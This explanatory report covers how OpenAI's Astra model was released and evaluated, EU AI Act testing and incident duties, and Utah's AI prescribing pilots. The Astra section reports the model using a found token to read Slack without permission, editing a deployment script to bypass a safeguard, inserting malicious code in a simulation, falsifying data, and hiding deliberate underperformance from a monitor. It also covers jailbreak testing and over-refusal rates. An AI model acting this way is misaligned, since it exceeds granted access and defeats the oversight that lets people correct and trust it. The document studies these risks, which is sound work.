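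The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's as something a user would strongly object to. In one case, Astra found a service's secret login token while investigating duplicate notifications and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission. In another, a safeguard blocked Astra from deploying unreviewed code, so it edited the deployment script to make an exception.

The monitor flagged no action by either model as part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, zero cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 55 per million. That bound assumes that the monitor would detect such a plan and that Astra behaves the same way when it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI also says that its own coding work differs from what customers do, so the figures are better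 evidence about the risk from internal use than about the risk from the public release.

### When each group got the model

On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days". Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan objected to waiting behind corporate security teams. 0dev's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Apologizes for Chaotic GPT-6 Astra Rollout*, an anonymous web page online by 5 September, reported that Altman had apologised for the rollout and announced that all paid plans now had access.

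| Group | Access to Astra |
|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Weeks before launch |
| Outside safety testers | Before launch, for as little as three days |
| Selected Daybreak organisations | 3 September |
| Alpha testers for advanced security work | Planned for launch |
| Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers | By 5 September |
| Developers using the API | By the following week |
| Amazon Bedrock customers | September |
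| Daybreak Blue members | Planned for after the alpha test, with no date given |

From the Enterprise date, companies could choose to use Astra, but employees had to wait for an administrator to enable it because OpenAI left access off by default. The administrator could also limit which websites and applications Astra could use, and widen its access later. Amazon made the model generally available in September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

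The first organisations had a head start of about two days, shorter than even the government-approved preview of GPT-5.6. That was too short to be of much use, given how slowly Project Glasswing's findings had led to patches. The organisations also started with the full production safeguards, so they couldn't use Astra's strongest security capabilities. OpenAI had announced the wider release before they could report anything. The delay may have revealed an outage or an obvious fault, but it can't have produced much evidence about safety.

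Once Astra was widely available, OpenAI relaxed a different restriction. On 29 September, it added a section to Astra's safety report on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them on its more expensive plans and, on 2 December, extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

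### The Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's tiers for security work go back to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified defenders. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes three tiers in May 2026: GPT-5.5 for everyone, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for verified defenders, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a few organisations with specialised, authorised work.

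In August, OpenAI reorganised the upper levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the system that screens cybersecurity requests but leaves the model unchanged, so the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. When OpenAI asked for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection to read browser cookies, GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, complied.

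Security researchers' complaints had led to this new model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models often refused defenders' requests. OpenAI had heard the same complaint about GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the requests in an internal test of advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, so the feedback loop worked quickly. But the test measures only how often the model completes requests, and a higher rate is an improvement only if OpenAI has vetted the users well.

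Blue makes a similarly large difference to the work that Astra will do. OpenAI measured how many security tasks the models completed with and without it:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Blue made little difference to the advanced attack requests, and Astra completed only 3.5% of them. A team that needed help with such an attack would have got more of it from GPT-5.6-Cyber, although Astra was the more capable model.

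The results OpenAI used to advertise Astra's hacking ability, including the perfect ExploitBench score, came from Blue access, so ordinary customers could not reproduce them. Most Blue members couldn't at first either, since OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* page for developers still listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the default model two days after the launch.

Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, and requires them to attest legally that their work is authorised. Individual members have needed a hardware security key since 1 September. Those who don't turn on the extra account security get only the standard version of Astra. OpenAI is also adding to the limits it introduced with GPT-5.6 on high-risk organisations and places. Members include large security suppliers such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Sophos, which Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak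 partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* says will use the models to protect their own customers.

OpenAI also applies a stricter setting to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many that it would normally accept. OpenAI may invite the user to apply for trusted access, which gives a wrongly flagged defender a way out of the restriction. A business that sells a product built on Astra can attach a user identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can restrict one suspicious user without cutting off the whole business.

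### What the refusal figures measure

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored low partly because OpenAI tested with jailbreak attempts that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half of these attempts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra can't have scored this well simply by learning to recognise familiar attacks.

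The test covered the model on its own, without OpenAI's classifiers. This matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would be:

$$1-0.915^{10}\approx 0.59$$

The same calculation for Sol gives more than 99%. Astra is a clear improvement, but a persistent attacker would probably get past the model eventually. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers and on banning the account.

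OpenAI also tested the safeguards together. Four private red-teaming firms attacked them through a special connection that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. The firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, but the company says it has added protections against them. Its red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made their task easier than an outside attacker's.

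Before the launch, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend". They might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* notes that the general version still helped with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws.

The best outside measurement of these wrongful refusals comes from biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that a research team would notice. OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests in general, so the increase is probably concentrated in sensitive fields.

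Customers can also lose work when the new misalignment monitor detects signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and continue. In the API, the task stops. Businesses can have alerts sent to their security teams, but OpenAI can't always explain an interruption in detail to customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

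The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor intervenes. When software sends each API request separately, without a lasting record of the conversation, the monitor can issue alerts but can't pause the work. So a company that connects Astra to important systems still needs its own limits on what the model can do.

### Who checks OpenAI's decision

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed. Under the framework, it brings in outside evaluators only when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. It did so for Astra, and the evaluators found problems that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

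In one test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking tasks with a possible shortcut, which was to attack an outside system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute then built a different simulation, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. With no instructions about the internet, Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 attempts. In some of them it invented fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into a project. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500.

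The simulated attacks harmed nobody, and Astra often suspected that the environment wasn't real, so it might behave better in a real one. But its perfect record in OpenAI's test didn't extend to a similar situation. The ban worked well, which suggests that customers should state the limits of a task even when they seem obvious.

The outside tests before launch were short. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs but showed awareness of being tested in up to half of the samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

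OpenAI also found that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test and usually avoid detection. When researchers told the models to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read their reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time, against nearly 100% for Sol. Hidden underperformance can't have lowered Astra's cyber rating, which is Critical, the highest level. It matters more for AI self-improvement, where Astra stayed below the High threshold. There is no sign that Astra underperformed on those tests, but OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably detect a covert attempt.

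Outside evaluators also depend on the vendor for permission to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) discloses at the top of its post on the test that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. An evaluator that disagrees with the vendor's edits can decline to publish, but then readers might never learn that the test took place.

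METR had already tried looking inside companies instead of testing one release at a time. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR could also state publicly that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge a report whose full contents they can't see. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round that ran from August to October.

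Two companies then gave assessors a more permanent position. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

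OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter a great deal when a model goes from its first customers to general release in two days. The agreements came more than two months after Astra's launch, too late to affect it. The assessors also rely mainly on publicity, unlike bank examiners, who report to a regulator that can penalise the bank.

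METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available indication of what inside access adds. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, and an updated version that anticipated changes to the company's public report. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

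METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the assurance will weaken as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic keeps the same safeguards.

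Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

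## The EU AI Act: supervised testing before sale and reporting duties afterwards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some exchanges of information a legal duty for high-risk systems, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access voluntarily. A vendor can test such a system under a regulator's supervision. The vendor must assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, then keep collecting evidence on how it performs, and customers must report problems. Hardly any of this has been tried, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

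### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check before sale, such as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The second is to have an intended use in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

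A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk label if it does only a minor task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as those that rank job applicants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and set the current dates. It also narrowed the product route, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

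| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Testing in real-world conditions | 2 August 2026 |
| Every member state has a sandbox or shares one | 2 August 2027 (originally 2026) |
| Duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

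Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor sells the first copy of a CV-screening system in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives vendors an incentive to leave a system unchanged, because redesigning it in response to customers' complaints could end the exemption.

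The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting, because the Omnibus delayed only three sections of the Act. But one of those sections defines what counts as high-risk, so it is hard to see which systems the monitoring and reporting duties could cover before December 2027.

### What a firm gains from a sandbox

In the first phase, which is optional, a vendor applies to a regulatory sandbox, an idea that came from UK financial regulation in 2016, and agrees a plan with the national authority. The vendor then develops and tests its system for a limited time while the authority advises on risks and legal requirements. The authority can suspend the test, or end the vendor's participation if there is no way to reduce a serious risk enough. In some UK schemes, the organisation that will use the system also takes part in the testing,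 but the EU plan is an agreement between the vendor and the authority.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a firm leaving a regulatory sandbox receives an exit report on what it did and learned, and can ask for written proof of the activities it completed. Regulators and certifiers must take both documents "positively into account", which should speed up later checks.

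Regulators also can't fine the firm for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If a data-protection authority helped supervise the test and gave guidance, this protection also covers fines under data-protection law.

A firm testing a system in a sandbox still has to pay for any damage the system does to other people. If a screening system discriminates against an applicant, the applicant can seek compensation under national law. An authority that took no part in the sandbox can still fine the firm under its own rules.

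A firm can sell an AI system without entering a sandbox, and an exit report from a sandbox doesn't give it permission to sell. Even a firm whose test was stopped by the authority could try to sell the system later, although it would risk an investigation.

A firm can limit what other companies learn from its exit report. The Commission can read the report only if the firm agrees, and it can be published only if both the firm and the authority agree. Each authority must publish at least a summary of its annual report, including incidents and lessons. The consent rules are reasonable protection for trade secrets, but a competitor about to repeat the firm's mistake may have to wait a year for a general description of it.

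### One working sandbox

Only Spain had a sandbox in operation in August 2025, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026). Five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 hadn't announced any plans. The number in operation has probably risen since, but the Omnibus gave governments another year, so they have less reason to hurry.

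Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems in 2025. In December, the Spanish authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on that experience. This is the best example so far of an EU sandbox producing something other firms can use. Nobody can yet tell whether a company that follows the guidelines will satisfy an inspector, because the duties they cover haven't taken effect.

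Germany has only simulated a sandbox so far, in a pilot described on the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page. The agency is also taking part in a European pilot called EUSAiR. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) presents technical sandboxes as the foundation of regulatory learning, but twelve systems in one country are a small basis for learning about a law whose scope ranges from border control to lifts.

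The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to open an EU-level sandbox. It would cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A frontier developer could test its own recruitment or credit product there, though smaller firms would get priority.

### Testing on real people

A vendor can also test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The test doesn't count as putting the system on the market, so the vendor can run it before the system has passed its assessment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page has the current rules:

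1. The vendor sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, in the country where the test will take place.
2. The authority approves the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, its silence counts as approval unless national law says otherwise.
3. The vendor registers the test in an EU database. Tests in policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.
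4. The test runs for no longer than it needs to, and for six months at most. The vendor can add up to six more months by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why.

Test participants must give informed consent. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, the vendor must explain the purpose and length of the test and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People can refuse to take part or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Police can run tests without consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but the test must not harm participants, and the police must delete participants' data afterwards.

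The vendor must be able to reverse or disregard any of the system's decisions. It must report any serious incident, and it must reduce the risk at once or else suspend or end the test. It is liable for any damage caused by the test.

Consent is difficult in recruitment because applicants may suspect that refusing will count against them, even when told it won't. The people who refuse may also be those the system would treat worst, such as applicants who don't want software to read about a long illness. Without them, the test would make the system look fairer than it is.

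Six months may also be too short to detect bias. Suppose 1,000 applicants take part, of whom 40 have declared a disability. The system shortlists 30% of the others, so if the two groups are equally qualified, it should shortlist about 12 of the 40, but it shortlists eight. A fair system would shortlist eight or fewer about 11% of the time, so the vendor can't conclude much from this result.

Now suppose a large employer uses the same system on 10,000 applicants, 400 of them with a declared disability. The system shortlists 80 of the 400 instead of the expected 120, a shortfall that would almost never happen by chance. The disparity is the same as in the test, but only the employer has enough applicants to detect it. A vendor therefore needs information from its customers even after a careful trial.

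### Who lets the system onto the market

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the remaining steps, which include a declaration of conformity, the CE mark and registration.

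For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, vendors assess their own systems, and an outside certifier is involved only for some biometric systems. AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing procedure, which often requires an outside certifier.

So the vendor of a CV-screening system decides for itself whether to release it, much as OpenAI did with Astra, and no regulator has to agree before the first customer uses it. The vendor has less freedom than OpenAI had, because the law sets the requirements and a regulator can inspect the paperwork later. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

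An enterprise user can legally become the vendor by giving an existing AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may take on the vendor's duties. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the employer technical access for testing.

The original vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Another clause may help some employers, because it requires companies that supply a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information they will provide. Still, a frontier developer could avoid much of the duty to share information by adding one sentence to its terms, and an employer that ignored the sentence would be responsible for a model it knew little about.

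### What vendors and employers must watch for

After sale, the vendor must run a post-market monitoring system. For as long as people use the product, the vendor must systematically collect and analyse data from customers and other sources, and check whether the product still meets the requirements. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* page shows. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for vendors of listed systems.

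Much of the evidence has to come from enterprise users. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must:

- use the system according to the vendor's instructions, and put trained people with real authority in charge of overseeing it
- monitor how it works and pass relevant information to the vendor
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them, and tell applicants that they are subject to it
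- suspend the system, and inform the vendor or distributor and the authority, if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk.

The employer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the vendor writes. If the instructions don't mention comparing rejection rates between groups, an employer could follow them and never notice discrimination.

The Omnibus makes such comparisons easier by letting employers use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to check for bias when other data isn't enough. It also states that employers are not obliged to make these checks.

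### When something serious happens

A serious incident, as Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition, is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The vendor must report it as soon as it finds a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets the outer limits:

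| Type of incident | Latest report after the vendor learns of it |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A vendor can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The AI Act requires makers of medical devices, who already report accidents under other laws, to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

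The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early-warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission immediately, so the Commission should be able to see when employers in different countries have the same problem. The final guidance was due in August 2025, but the Commission did not publish this draft until late September.

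### A biased CV-screening system, step by step

Suppose a French company puts a new CV-screening system on sale in January 2028, after the duties begin. A Spanish retailer uses it on the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example. On Monday 4 September, an analyst discovers that the system shortlists 20% of disabled applicants and 30% of the rest. Recruiters reread some of the rejected CVs and find well-qualified people. The system treats a long gap in employment as a lack of experience, so it has been rejecting applicants who had been ill.

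Disability is health data. The retailer may use it for this check only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, and must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. EU law bans disability discrimination in employment, so the finding probably counts as a serious incident. If the vendor hears about it the same day, the process runs as follows:

| Date (2028) | Who acts | What they must do |
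|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Retailer | Stop using the system, and tell the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the Spanish authority |
| Immediately afterwards | Vendor | Investigate with the retailer, correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, and inform distributors and affected customers |
| By 19 September | Vendor | Report the incident to the Spanish authority |
| On receiving the report | Spanish authority | Inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission |
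| By 26 September | Spanish authority | Take appropriate measures |

The last date assumes the vendor uses all 15 days. The authority's seven-day deadline runs from the vendor's report, not the retailer's earlier warning, though the authority may act sooner. If the retailer can't reach the vendor, it has to take over the reporting.

The deadline could be much shorter if the system had harmed applicants in several countries, because the fault could then count as a widespread infringement, which the vendor must report by 6 September. The retailer sees only its own applicants, so it can't tell whether the harm is that widespread. The vendor would have two days to find out from its other customers, which is realistic only if it has been collecting their data all along.

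If the vendor had built the system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI or Google might, it would report to the AI Office instead. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the vendor or its legal representative is based. The Act doesn't explicitly require the AI Office to tell the customer's country, so the Spanish authority might depend on the retailer's own warning.

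The retailer, the vendor and the authority can each stop the system. The retailer must suspend its own use. If the vendor hosts the system, it can switch it off for everyone. The authority can order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, and can ban or restrict it if the vendor doesn't comply. Rejected applicants can't stop the system, but they can complain to the authority and ask the retailer to explain the system's role in the decision.

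The vendor must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident, for example by retraining the model. A substantially modified version also needs a new conformity assessment, which the vendor again does itself.

The first step is the weakest, because a retailer that reports the problem comes close to admitting that it discriminated against job applicants, who could then sue. A retailer that never compared the two groups would have nothing to report, and the Act doesn't oblige it to make the comparison. Some employers will check anyway, because they want good staff or fear a worse scandal later, but the employers with the biggest problems will probably report the least.

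### Late standards, few staff and the cost to small firms

The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A vendor that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

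Vendors that assess their own products especially need these standards, which are the closest thing they have to a detailed exit criterion. The EU cited delays in the standards and in the national authorities as reasons for postponing the duties. The delay in the standards is a fair reason, since companies can't sensibly prepare for unfinished tests. However, the new dates are fixed, so vendors will have the same problem in December 2027 if the standards are late again.

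Staffing is harder to fix by changing a date. Marcelin warns that some countries may give their authorities far fewer resources than others, and that vendors might pick the most lenient sandbox. The World Bank found that in financial sandboxes, extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. The EU's answer is to set common rules for all sandboxes and let countries share one. The Commission had drafted the rules but not adopted them by April 2026. The Omnibus also promises the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money isn't guaranteed.

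A shortage of staff would do the most damage in real-world testing. If an authority is too busy to read a testing plan, the vendor can start after 30 days in any country that accepts silence as approval. The test would then begin without review, like the software release in *Silent Success* that passed even though nobody had run the checks.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly bought time, with changes "more cosmetic than real". The Omnibus does help smaller companies somewhat. They can file simpler technical documentation, many can run a simpler quality-management system, and their maximum fines are lower. The Commission must also identify requirements it can relax for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

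Raposo is mostly right, though, in the case of a small company selling CV-screening software. It will have less paperwork but must still meet the same basic requirements on data, oversight and accuracy. It is less clear whether those requirements are excessive, because a biased system does as much harm to applicants when a start-up sells it, and estimates of the cost will be largely guesswork until companies have complied for a year or two.

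The feedback with the greatest effect so far came from companies and authorities that weren't ready for the Act, and lawmakers responded by postponing its deadlines. Spain's supervised testing of 12 systems led to guidelines. Employers have no duty under the Act to report a biased screening system until December 2027, so the process of reporting from employer to vendor to regulator is still untested. Even then, reports may be slow to arrive, because the systems most employers already use will be exempt until their vendors redesign them.

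## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: supervision that loosens after a set number of patients

Utah's regulatory sandbox is further along than most of those the EU requires, and companies are already using it to test AI on patients. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions. On 5 October, Nolla Health began using AI to write new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, physicians must approve every prescription at first. After a set number of patients, the AI issues prescriptions first and physicians review them afterwards. Later, physicians check only a sample.

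### What the state waives and what it gets in return

A company that wants to test an AI product applies to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes a specific rule for a limited time. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists what a company must show first: technical skill, enough money, benefits that probably outweigh the risks, a plan for monitoring those risks, and limits on the size and length of the test.

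The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the title. The division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. It also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. That is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are unchanged. Patients keep their right to sue.

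In return, Doctronic sends the office a monthly report. It must include how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, what users complained about, and a random selection of cases with names removed. Doctronic must also report any patient harm it learns of.

The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, without proving that the product hurt anyone. Ordinary licensing law then applies again. By contrast, the Commerce Department had to rely on a disputed use of export law to take Fable 5 offline. A first agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. Doctronic needed a new decision to continue after its first term ended in October 2026.

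### Nolla's acne pilot

A patient pays a $4.99 subscription, answers questions about their health and uploads photos of their face. The AI assesses the acne and chooses a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients then check in weekly, and that Nolla refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. Patients can also ask for a free video consultation with a physician at any hour.

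The AI can prescribe only mild topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. "Hard stops" block or refer certain patients, including those who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

Physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two Utah physicians must independently approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Up to the 500th patient, physicians then review prescriptions after the fact, and beyond that they review a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Other accounts differ slightly. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, and the state's FAQ describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly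 audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third.

Before Nolla can apply to advance, it must treat 100 people, and the AI must have agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no hard stops. The FAQ requires this record across "hundreds of cases", so either a patient can count as more than one case or the first stage will include more than 100 patients.

### The earlier pilot: renewing 192 medicines

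Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose. It handles a request as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Doctronic checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue lab tests.
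4. It approves the renewal or refers the patient to a physician.
5. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The original list had 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins to treatments for depression, diabetes and heart failure. It excluded controlled substances and, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), injectable drugs and treatments for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. But the list included apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding.

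Utah has since approved other renewal pilots, including one by Legion Health for psychiatric medicines. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* gives that pilot's thresholds.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines | Assess acne and prescribe |
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients (since changed) | First 250 renewals | First 100 patients |
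| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 renewals | Up to about the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly checks | A sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Doctronic's agreement listed what the company would measure but set no required scores, so a count of 250 patients was the only numerical condition for leaving the first phase. The later pilots have exit criteria beyond a patient count.

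### What a clean record at each threshold would show

By the rule of three, if a system handles *n* patients in a row without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Patients without a serious error | Highest rate still compatible | Errors per 10,000 later patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (end of Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% | 120 |
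| 500 (end of Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (end of Doctronic's second phase) | 0.24% | 24 |

A 3% error rate would be tolerable in treating mild acne, because most mistakes are easy to correct. If the cream irritates the patient's skin or does nothing, the patient can stop using it and report the problem at the next check-in. The same rate would be too high for blood thinners. Even after 1,250 renewals without an error, the AI could be wrongly renewing them for 24 patients in every 10,000, and some of those patients could bleed internally. Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. A physician therefore needs to take over quickly when the AI refuses a renewal out of caution.

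The bound is much higher for blood thinners because the patients take a mix of drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, there would be little more than one per drug, and only six or seven would be taking any of the five drugs that the list classes as preventing clots. The state has partly fixed this by now requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can leave the first phase, and the office must still approve the move. For a group of blood thinners, that lowers the bound to 1.2%, which is still high for a drug that can kill.

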